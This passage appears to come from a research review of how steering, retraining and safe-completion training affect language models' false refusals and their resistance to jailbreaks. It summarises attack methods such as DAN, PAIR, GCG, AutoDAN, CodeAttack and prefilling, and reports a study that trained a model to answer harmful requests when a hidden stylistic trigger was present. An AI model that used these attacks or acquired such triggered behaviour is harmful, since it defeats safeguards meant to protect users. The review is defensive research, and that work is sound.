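Goyal and Daumé III attribute the losses to overlap between the model's activations for jailbreak prompts and for harmless ones. They plotted layer-20 activations at the last token of each prompt in two dimensions. Harmful queries with a jailbreak prefix lay much closer to harmless queries than harmful queries without one did. A vector that makes the model answer prompts in the harmless region would then also make it answer the jailbreak prompts.

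The plots use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The first two components capture as much of that variation as any two directions can, but an activation has thousands of dimensions, and the variation that matters for safety may be small. For example, suppose prompts differ by ten units in length and style, while harmful and harmless prompts differ by one unit in a third direction, with almost no spread within each group. The plot would show length and style, and the two groups could overlap completely even though a simple classifier using the third direction would separate them perfectly.

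Groups that separate in the plot are also separable in the full space, but groups that overlap in the plot may not overlap in the full space. Jailbreak prefixes also add a lot of text, and some of the movement in the plot could come from that text instead of from a change in how the model represents harm. The plots don't show whether the prompts nearest the harmless group are the ones whose answers become harmful after steering, and checking that would be a more direct test.

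Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, avoided part of the problem by measuring two directions chosen for their meaning. One separates harmful from harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and the other tracks refusal just before the answer begins. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful attacks differed:

- DAN prompts activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed refusal;
- PAIR prompts did the reverse;
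- CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task, suppressed both.

For persona attacks like those in Goyal and Daumé III's test, this suggests a narrower overlap. The model's activations still mark the request as harmful, but the refusal signal is weak. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) similarly found that activations align less with the refusal direction when the model reads a jailbreak. If a jailbreak has already weakened that signal, a steering vector that weakens it further could be enough to make the model answer. The weaker signal would also explain why protecting refusals of plain harmful requests doesn't protect against personas, since plain requests start with a much stronger one.

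### A shift in the first few tokens

*Steering Externalities* offers a different explanation, based on how an answer begins. Xiong and colleagues considered a setting where developers steer a model for ordinary reasons and attackers can only send it prompts. They tested two steering vectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One was a compliance vector, which came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying opening. The other came from 400 pairs of requests, where only one request in each pair included an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard data format.

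Both vectors worked as intended. Compliance steering cut refusals of harmless everyday instructions from 18% to 1% on Gemma, though only from 2% to 0% on Llama 3. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Steering made the models less safe even without a jailbreak. On HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, compliance steering raised the attack success rate against Llama 3 from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised it against Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also made Llama 2 more vulnerable to CoP, an adaptive attack in which another language model combines persuasion strategies. CoP's success rate rose from 77% to 95% with compliance steering and to 88.75% with JSON steering. Success rates also rose for two other adaptive attacks, from 10% to 20% for PAIR and from 20% to 34% for TAP, a related method that searches through several lines of attack. These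 two tests used only 50 requests each, so the PAIR result is a change from five successes to ten.

Compliance steering did much more damage on plain requests in Xiong and colleagues' experiments than in Goyal and Daumé III's. One reason may be how each team chose the steering strength. Goyal and Daumé III penalised compliance with harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues looked for good answers to harmless instructions and a low refusal rate, but they measured refusals on questions from SorryBench, a set of harmful requests. This would favour a vector that suppresses true refusals. They also steered nine layers at once, while Goyal and Daumé III steered one.

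Their account of the mechanism splits the probability of an answer y to a prompt x into two parts:

P(y|x) = P(first k tokens|x) × P(remaining tokens|x, first k tokens)

If safety training mainly affects the first part, steering need only make compliant openings more common to exploit the shallow protection described earlier.

To test this explanation, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful answers written by another model and compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities at each position. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. This fits the explanation, but the measure they used, KL divergence, shows only how much the probabilities changed, not whether the change in the opening caused the harmful answers. A stronger test would be to make both models begin with the same words and compare what they write next. If the explanation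 is right, most of the difference in safety should disappear.

Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes the model's activations for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones, which is close to Goyal and Daumé III's explanation. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama 3's activations, 60.8% of harmful prompts moved into the harmless region under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering. They made the plot with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, and they caution that the plot is only illustrative.

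Their own refusal figures are another reason for caution. On SorryBench, compliance steering cut Llama 3's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while JSON steering cut it only to 83%, even though the two vectors moved almost equal shares of prompts across the boundary in the plot. Crossing that boundary is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

### Steering can also make a model safer

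A steering vector's effect on safety depends on its direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy and self-awareness, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built each vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers that differed only in whether the chosen option showed the trait. They attacked the models with prefix injection and refusal suppression, the two competing-objective attacks from Wei and colleagues.

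Steering raised attack success by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised it, as one would expect, but it is less obvious why steering towards coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

The overlap between the vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the effect much better than the trait's meaning did. Li and colleagues measured this overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. Under prefix injection, overlap explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in each of the five larger models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it explained only 2% under prefix injection but 88% under refusal suppression. Each of these regressions has only nine points, one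 per trait.

In the Qwen models, steering with a vector that pointed away from refusal reduced false refusals, and steering with one aligned with refusal sharply increased them. Steering away from refusal thus makes a model both more helpful on harmless requests and easier to jailbreak.

But overlap with a single refusal direction explains only part of the effect. When Li and colleagues removed the component along that direction from each vector, the average effect on attack success usually shrank by only 15% to 25% in the larger models. For Qwen2.5-14B under prefix injection, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed component. The overlap might also be a good predictor because it tends to occur alongside whatever makes attacks succeed more often.

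A follow-up by two of the same researchers supports the first possibility. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learned which direction to remove instead of assuming it was the refusal direction. Their method searches for the removal that best preserves refusals of harmful requests, while limiting changes to the intended trait and increases in false refusals. They trained it on plain harmful requests and three fixed jailbreak templates, then added three adaptive attacks to the evaluation. The average attack success rates were:

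| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Steering can therefore be done without making the model less safe in at least some cases. But the vectors in this experiment controlled corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, none of which requires the model to refuse less. When a vector is meant to reduce false refusals, its useful part may be much harder to separate from its dangerous part.

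Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) came closer to that problem in *OPIUM*. They started with a vector that makes a model refuse more and adjusted it so that the model's activations would match those of the steered model on harmful prompts and the unsteered model on harmless ones. Compared with no steering, full compliance with harmless prompts rose from 56.3% to 61.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, and attack success fell from 32.5% to 27.5%. The gain in compliance came from turning partial answers into full ones, since direct refusals rose from 4.7% to 5.7%. On Llama 3.1 8B, full compliance fell by 2.7 points. The harmful requests were all plain, so the experiment didn't test whether the adjusted vector would withstand jailbreaks.

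Xiong and colleagues did test a similar fix against the CoP jailbreak attack. They built a new compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant answers and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. The attack succeeded against Llama 3 73% of the time without steering, 93% with the original vector and 76% with the new one. But the new vector reduced refusals of harmless instructions only from 2 to 1 out of 100, so it may have been safer mainly because it changed the model's behavior so little.

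### What carries over to training

Training could in principle produce the same model as steering. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can build either steering operation, adding a vector or ablating one, directly into a model's weights. The steered model is then an ordinary model with slightly different weights, which training could also reach. If raising the refusal threshold is the easiest way to reduce a training loss on falsely refused prompts, training may raise it, as the conversational loss in Self-RedTeam mostly did.

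However, unlike a fixed vector, training can change how the layers compute activations, so that jailbroken and harmless prompts end up further apart. Chua and colleagues' method, also called HARC, does this deliberately. It trains the model so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions, while harmless requests activate neither. It applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because the harmfulness signal often returns during generation after a prompt has suppressed it.

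After this training, Llama 3.1 8B's activations for DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region occupied by its activations for plain harmful requests. Average success across four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and false refusals on XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without the rule about directions, cut attack success to 15.7% but raised false refusals to 23.9%, so the data alone can't explain why both rates fell.

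CodeAttack was the exception. Its prompts stayed close to harmless ones, and its success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues think the method strengthens an existing harmfulness signal, so it has little to strengthen when an attack suppresses both signals. They did not test attacks designed against HARC. The result shows that the overlap between jailbroken and harmless prompts can be reduced for at least some attacks, but training only for fewer false refusals may not reduce it.

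These steering experiments also used ordinary chat models that had not gone through attacker-defender training. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score under jailbreaks was 0.55 before Goyal and Daumé III steered it, so its resistance was already weak. An adversarially trained model might have more resistance to spare, or it might depend heavily on the refusal signal that steering suppresses. Researchers could test this by making two versions of one such model, one steered and one trained further, with false refusals reduced by the same amount, and running the same adaptive attacks against both.

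## Can retraining reduce false refusals without weakening robustness?

Retraining can reduce false refusals without making a model easier to jailbreak, at least with the attacks researchers have tried. But it sometimes does weaken robustness, and many of the models in these experiments weren't very robust to begin with. The result depends largely on how the training data teaches a model to handle harmful requests, and robustness falls most clearly when the data doesn't cover such requests at all.

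### Training on helpful data alone

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 20,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. When they read its answers to malicious instructions, 44 of the first 50 were unsafe. Mixing in 500 to 1,000 examples of safe answers, mostly refusals, made the model much less harmful without lowering its AlpacaEval score. With 2,000 such examples, it was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe XSTest prompts.

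Bianchi and colleagues' results don't show that training on helpful data removes refusals, because LLaMA had no safety training to begin with. They also tested only direct requests and expected skilled attackers to jailbreak even their safer models.

"Helpful data" can also refer to very different datasets. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base Llama 3 8B model on 12,000 examples from either of two general datasets, Tulu 3, a broad mixture of tasks, or OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning. The Tulu 3 version responded safely to every harmful request in AdvBench, while the OpenThoughts version responded safely to only 17.1%. On harmless prompts that look harmful, the OpenThoughts version gave useful answers 97.3% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the Tulu 3 version. Tulu 3 presumably contains refusals and OpenThoughts few or none.

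Helpful data can also undo a model's refusals. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) started with Llama 2 7B Chat, which scored 0% on the paper's measure of harmfulness. Fine-tuning (further training) on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers raised the score to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples that asked for lists raised it to 56.3%, and similar examples from another dataset raised it to 68.7%.

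The paper's explanation is that a model trained on many similar examples adapts too closely to them and loses some of its earlier safety training. Both groups did more damage than examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. But that comparison included no random sample of 100 examples, so it can't separate the effect of similarity from that of fine-tuning on any small set.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the safety data instead. They trained the base Llama 2 7B model on general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, chosen to be similar or dissimilar to the later fine-tuning data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports that harmfulness after fine-tuning was up to 10.33% higher with similar safety examples than with dissimilar ones.

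This casts some doubt on the idea that harmless lookalikes are the best remedy for false refusals, since lookalikes resemble safety data by design. But the harmless data in this study consisted of everyday instructions and chat summaries, so the study didn't test the effect of lookalikes. Mixing refusals into the same training run might also prevent the damage.

Checking that a retrained model still refuses plain harmful requests may not be enough to show that it is still robust. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards misbehaviour. In one set of runs, they rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, for answering harmful requests that had a particular stylistic trigger, and penalised it for answering the same requests without the trigger. Within 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers to new requests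 with the trigger rose from 8% to 82%, while the rate for plain requests barely changed.

Khursheed and colleagues first taught some models a written set of rules, including one against causing harm. These models learned the bad behaviour more slowly, reaching a rate of 60% after 60 steps, but caught up with the original model by step 120. Continuing to reward rule-following on some of the other prompts limited the rate to 65% at step 120. In 92% of their harmful answers, these models reasoned that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training.

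No developer trying to reduce false refusals would choose this reward, but the judge errors described earlier could create it by accident.

### Teaching reasons instead of stock refusals

*FalseReject* tries to teach models to distinguish prompts that only look harmful from those that are. Its training set has about 15,000 harmless prompts on 44 sensitive topics. One language model writes a prompt that sounds dangerous, a second judges whether it is, and the process keeps the prompt only if at least one of four test models refuses it. *FalseReject* therefore trains on harmless prompts that models refuse, some of which *Self-Mined Hardness* discards.

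Each stored answer distinguishes a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, responds to the safe one in detail and warns about the other. These answers resemble safe completions, which give whatever help is safe and leave out the rest. The researchers mixed 1,300 of these examples with 12,000 from Tulu 3 and compared the resulting models with models trained on Tulu 3 alone.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of useful answers, including safe partial answers, rose from 65.5% to 99.2% on *FalseReject*'s test prompts and from 53.3% to 77.5% on OR-Bench's hard set. The smaller gain on OR-Bench is probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar prompts, because the same process generated *FalseReject*'s training and test prompts.

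Zhang, Xu and colleagues then attacked three pairs of models with 200 harmful requests. The table gives attack success for the models trained without and with the *FalseReject* data. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. AutoDAN repeatedly mutates a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. The researchers ran two variants of it.

| Model | GCG | Prefilling | AutoDAN, first variant | AutoDAN, second variant |
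|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.5% → 45.5% | 33.5% → 27.5% | 79.0% → 75.5% | 87.0% → 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.5% → 46.0% | 40.0% → 31.5% | 87.5% → 86.5% | 91.0% → 90.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | not reported | 49.0% → 48.5% | 84.0% → 79.5% | 86.0% → 79.0% |

Attack success fell in all 11 comparisons, though most of the drops are small enough to be chance, since a rate near 50% on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points. GCG and AutoDAN are stronger tests than a fixed list of prompts because they search for prompts that work, but the experiment's description doesn't state whether the researchers repeated the search for each model.

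The bigger problem is that none of these models was robust before the *FalseReject* data was added. AutoDAN already succeeded at least 79% of the time without it, so the models had little robustness to lose. The results show that retraining can reduce false refusals without making a weakly defended model worse, but they don't show whether a well-defended model would keep its defences.

The data can also make a model that rarely refuses more cautious. When the researchers added the reasoning version of *FalseReject* to OpenThoughts, Llama 3 8B's rate of safe responses to AdvBench rose from 17.1% to 100%, even though every added prompt was harmless. This is probably because the answers in *FalseReject* point out what would be unsafe and leave it out.

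Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed only the answers to harmful prompts. They took 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and split each answer into a stock refusal, such as an apology, and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They then trained pretrained models on 1,024 Alpaca examples plus one of three versions of the safety data:

| Model | Answers to harmful prompts in training | Safe XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak attack success | Average success on four jailbreak-style sets |
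|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal and reason | 39% | 19% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal only | 48% | 24% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reason only | 71% | 17% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal and reason | 49% | 16% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal only | 56% | 33% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | Reason only | 75% | 16% | 15% |

Leaving out the stock refusal greatly reduced false refusals, and the jailbreak results did not get worse. A moving threshold can't easily explain this. Using the earlier bell curves, a uniform shift large enough to raise Llama's XSTest compliance from 39% to 71% would also have raised WildJailbreak attack success from 19% to about 48%. Instead, it fell to 17%. The calculation is rough because the two test sets contain different kinds of prompts, but the gap is large.

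Compliance with plain harmful requests rose slightly on MaliciousInstruct, from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. Training on explanations that named the specific request raised XSTest compliance further, to 80% and 83%, but Kim and Kim's jailbreak comparison did not include models trained this way. All the jailbreak tests were fixed benchmarks, not adaptive attacks.

Stock refusals seem to increase false refusals partly because they are so uniform. When the researchers replaced the refusal with a cheerful fixed phrase thanking the user for asking, Llama's XSTest compliance was 44%, compared with 71% for reasons alone. With 15 differently worded refusals, it was 55%. One explanation is that the model can easily associate a fixed opening with a few alarming words, so it has less need to learn what makes a request harmful.

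To test this, Kim and Kim added the refusal only to training answers whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88% or higher in every other version of the training. The results for "money" were less specific. Compliance with harmless prompts containing "money" fell from 60% to 36% when that was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was chosen.

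Kim and Kumar take the use of reasons further in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They argue that reasoning models often decide to refuse before they have considered what a request might mean. Their model, SEAR-1.5B, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on harmful prompts they reward it for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. The scores are

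reasoning: min(M(z), 0.3)

answer: 1 − M(y)

where z is the reasoning, y is the answer, and M is the highest harm score from an automatic moderation system. The cap of 0.3 removes any reward for making the reasoning more harmful than that. On harmless prompts, the model earns a helpfulness score instead.

Training used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful ones came from WildJailbreak and two other datasets. The harmless ones were mostly ordinary instructions, with about a tenth from OR-Bench. The researchers applied each score only to the part of the text it rated. When they applied the sum of both scores to the whole output, harmful reasoning kept increasing, spread to harmless prompts and made the answers less helpful.

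Kim and Kumar attacked the models with PAIR and GCG, two adaptive methods, and aimed GCG at the opening of the reasoning. They measured compliance on XSTest, *FalseReject* and harmless prompts from a test of national security risks called Fortress. Their summary score is

√((S² + C²) / 2)

where S is the share of attacks that failed and C is the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained only on the safety of its final answer and 0.910 for the version that applied the sum to the whole output.

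This score can hide a trade-off, since a model that refused everything would still get 0.71. But neither S nor C can exceed 1, so a score of 0.930 means that both were at least 0.85. SEAR therefore combined reasonable compliance with resistance to adaptive attacks, which are a better test than a fixed benchmark. It is less certain how much of this result is due to the new reward, because each model averaged the weights from four training runs and the scores don't show how much those runs varied.

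SEAR was also somewhat better at recovering when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. Its final answers scored 0.901 for safety on one set of harmful requests, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on final answers. On Fortress's harmful prompts, the scores were 0.815 and 0.769. These scores cover only the final answers. If users can read the reasoning, a model that reasons through harmful plans may reveal harmful information that its answer leaves out.

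### Moving harmless prompts away from harmful ones

Other methods work directly on the model's activations. The circuit breakers method, which protected Llama but barely protected Qwen in Liu and colleagues' comparison, trains a model so that its activations for harmful answers no longer resemble the original ones. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *X-Boundary* that this also disrupts activations for harmless lookalikes, because the two sets of activations are often close together.

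Their method, also called X-Boundary, has three parts. It erases the original activations for harmful requests and answers, keeps those for safe text as they were, and pushes refusals away from helpful answers to lookalikes. The term that does the pushing is

L_s = average of max(0, cos(R(refusal), R₀(lookalike)))

where R gives the activations of the model in training and R₀ those of the original model. The penalty disappears once the activations for refusals and lookalikes are perpendicular.

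Lu and colleagues built their training data by adding harmful answers and harmless lookalikes to 1,680 safe conversations designed for safety training. They tested three attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns: ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo. The table shows their average figures across these attacks and across four tests of false refusal: XSTest, OR-Bench, PHTest and OKTest.

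| Model | Attack success: original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary | False refusals: original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 9.0% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 34.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 11.0% | 13.7% | 8.2% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 12.8% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 45.6% | 19.8% |

X-Boundary removed 77% to 84% of the false refusals that circuit breakers added, while losing only 1% to 6% of their robustness gain. This is a much better trade-off than Self-RedTeam achieved with its conversational loss, although the attacks and models differ. Attacks still succeeded more often against X-Boundary than against circuit breakers in seven of the nine combinations of model and attack, and equally often in the other two.

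The separation term may not be the only cause of the improvement, because X-Boundary also includes lookalikes among the examples whose activations it is meant to preserve. It is also unclear from the description of the comparison how far the attacks adapted to each defence. The attacker may have responded to the model's replies over several turns or reused prepared conversations.

Lu and colleagues' results also show that a model can refuse many harmless prompts and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. When they trained Qwen with gradient ascent, which makes known harmful answers less probable, it refused 70% of the harmless prompts on average. ActorAttack still succeeded 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.5% for X-Boundary, which refused only 12% of the harmless prompts.

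Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, use the same idea of erasing harmful activations but apply it less strongly where harmful and harmless prompts overlap. They first average the model's activations for 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. Each harmful example in a training batch then gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(−sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/T)

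where sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the example and that average, and a larger T makes the weights more even. The harmful examples that look most like harmless ones therefore count least.

They also inserted the start of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, to keep the model from refusing before it had enough context. They took 10,000 training examples each from WildJailbreak, WildGuard's training set and ordinary conversations.

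The following results come from their test of what the two changes added to the basic defence:

| Model | Version | WildGuardTest attack success | HarmBench attack success | False refusals on OR-Bench's hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 9.2% | 16.7% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Basic defence | 6.4% | 11.7% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | With both changes | 8.2% | 11.3% | 41.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 37.3% | 55.4% | 14.5% |
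| Mistral 7B | Basic defence | 4.2% | 11.3% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | With both changes | 13.7% | 22.7% | 27.9% |

On Llama, false refusals fell by 33 points and attack success hardly changed. On Mistral, false refusals fell by 22 points, but attack success tripled on WildGuardTest and doubled on HarmBench. Mistral lost a little over a quarter of its robustness gain on each test.

Mistral mostly became more willing to answer, and a uniform shift in its refusal threshold closely matches its results. A shift large enough to produce the fall in false refusals would have raised attack success to about 13% on WildGuardTest and 26% on HarmBench, and the actual rates were 13.7% and 22.7%. The same calculation for Llama predicts 26% and 38%, far above its actual rates, so Llama apparently got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

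The weights may explain why Mistral lost robustness. Many jailbreaks are harmful prompts in harmless-looking form, and the method reduces how much the model learns from such examples. As written, the formulas also divide the weighted loss by the batch size, even though the weights already sum to one. With batches of four, this would make the erasing term about a quarter as strong as before, whatever the weights. Some of the fall in false refusals could therefore come from weaker safety training in general.

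However, the results for different values of T don't support a simple version of either explanation. On Llama, nearly even weights at T = 4 gave lower attack success than the unweighted defence on both tests. These differences may be ordinary variation between training runs.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also ran a wider set of attacks, including PAIR, GCG and AutoDAN. PAIR's success rate on Mistral fell from 58.5% for the original model to 17.2% with their full method, but circuit breakers brought it down to 6.9%. On Qwen2.5-7B, their method lowered average attack success only from 18.1% to 17.1% and average false refusals only from 15.1% to 14.8%.

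X-Boundary did worse in the same comparison than in Lu and colleagues' own tests. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered average attack success only from 13.7% to 11.3% and raised false refusals from 40.3% to 41.8%. On Mistral, it cut attack success from 46.1% to 11.0% but doubled false refusals, from 13.5% to 27.4%. Most of these attacks fit into a single message, so protection against attacks spread over long conversations may not carry over to them.

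### Why some models kept their robustness

In every study where models stayed robust, researchers either trained them to handle harmful and harmless requests in the same run or used answers that explained the difference. Robustness fell most when researchers fine-tuned a finished model on data that contained no refusals or rewarded harmful answers. This fits the idea that training will change any behaviour its examples don't reinforce. But the studies differed in both the order of training and the content of the data, so we can't tell from these experiments whether good enough data would make it safe to restore helpfulness in a later stage.

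Including harmful examples isn't enough, though. Khursheed and colleagues penalised harmful answers to plain requests throughout training, but their model still answered disguised ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained on thousands of harmful prompts, and Mistral still lost some of its robustness. The more successful methods gave the model extra information about confusing cases. *FalseReject* explained both readings of a request, *Refuse without Refusal* kept the reason for refusing but dropped the formulaic wording, and X-Boundary separated lookalikes from refusals. Reducing the weight of confusing harmful examples also cuts false refusals, but the model then learns less from the cases where jailbreaks are most likely to succeed.

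The effect of retraining also depends on how strong the defence was to begin with. AutoDAN attacks succeeded most of the time against *FalseReject*'s comparison models, and Kim and Kim's models had been trained on only 256 safety examples. Mistral's basic defence had cut attack success to 4.2% on WildGuardTest, so it had much more robustness to lose. X-Boundary is the main evidence that a strong defence can stay robust after a large cut in false refusals, but its advantage shrank when other researchers tested it.

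The original model's refusal rate may also matter. Before any of this training, Llama 3 8B refused 65.2% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and Mistral refused 14.5%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare Llama to a tightly stretched spring that needs only a small release. A model that refuses so many harmless prompts probably has many refusals that do nothing to stop attacks, and training can remove those with little loss of robustness. Mistral had few such refusals at the start. Most of its later ones came from the defence, and removing them took away some of the protection.

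## Does rewarding safe partial answers remove the conflict?

Rewarding safe partial answers reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. It gives the model a better option than refusing or fully complying with a doubtful request, so a jailbreak gains less by making refusal a worse choice. But the model still has to judge how much detail is safe, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement instead.

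OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, two differently worded requests for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious. A model that decides whether to answer by judging the user's intent can give away dangerous details whenever that intent looks innocent, and many jailbreaks work by making it look innocent.

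### Scoring the answer

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model reads the safety policy for a type of request and writes an answer. It can answer in full, give only general and safe guidance, or refuse with a brief reason and alternatives. A judge filters out unsafe answers, and the model being trained learns to reproduce the remaining answers without seeing the policy.

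The second stage is reinforcement learning. For prompts that raise a safety issue, the reward is

r = h · s

where s measures how well the answer follows the policy, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for none, and h measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives and a clear explanation. A severe violation earns nothing however helpful it is, and a curt refusal earns little even though it is safe. AdvGame's preference for deflections over flat refusals has a similar purpose.

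OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy was based on whether the user wanted instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms but may not give detailed practical help. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

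### Why a third option helps

The earlier threshold example shows how rewarding safe partial answers could weaken competing-objective jailbreaks. When the model could only answer or refuse, its best choice was to answer whenever the probability of harm, p, was below (B + K)/(B + C). Here B is the gain from answering a harmless request, C is the loss from answering a harmful one, and K is the gain from following the attacker's instruction.

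Suppose the model can also give a partial answer that is always safe, is worth b, and still follows the instruction. A full answer is worth (1 − p)B − pC + K on average, and the partial answer is worth b + K. K cancels out, so the full answer is better only when

p < (B − b) / (B + C)

With B = 1, C = 9, K = 1 and b = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and no longer depends on the attacker's instruction.

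This works only if a safe answer can follow the instruction. If the attacker demands exact quantities, a partial answer loses K and the threshold is (B + K − b)/(B + C), or 0.15. Harmless users can also get less help. Without any attacker's instruction, the original model would have fully answered a request it rated 0.08, because its threshold was 0.10. The new model gives only a partial answer, though this is less frustrating than a false refusal.

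A good partial answer also makes training less sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge detects a harmful answer with probability d, setting s to 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. A harmful answer with helpfulness h = 0.9 then has an expected reward of 0.9(1 − d). This is more than a flat refusal with h = 0.1 earns if the judge misses more than 11% of such answers, but more than a safe partial answer with h = 0.6 earns only if the judge misses more than 67%.

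Slight violations are harder to prevent. An answer with s = 0.8 and h = 0.9 earns 0.72, more than the 0.60 for the safe partial answer. The reward can therefore favour a small leak if it makes the answer much more useful. (These scores are illustrations, not published values.)

### Comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training, and both used a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

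The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use. In dual-use prompts, the user's intent was unclear and the answer could be misused. The model also judged whether each answer was safe and rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The large gain on malicious prompts is partly a result of the scale, which scores a flat refusal as 1 and useful safe alternatives as 3.

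Safety fell slightly only on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. A reward that sometimes favours slight violations could produce this pattern, but so could other differences in what the two models learned.

The tests also included 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point and left safety unchanged. GPT-5 Thinking, however, was much safer than o3. Of its unsafe answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But that share would also fall if a model produced many more minor violations.

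Human ratings avoid that problem because they cover safe and unsafe answers alike. Three to five reviewers compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answers judged more helpful than the other model's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

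The share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

This is good evidence that a model can become more helpful without becoming less safe on ordinary traffic. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the prompts came from users in general rather than from attackers who kept revising them to defeat these particular models.

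### GPT-Red: safe completion under attack

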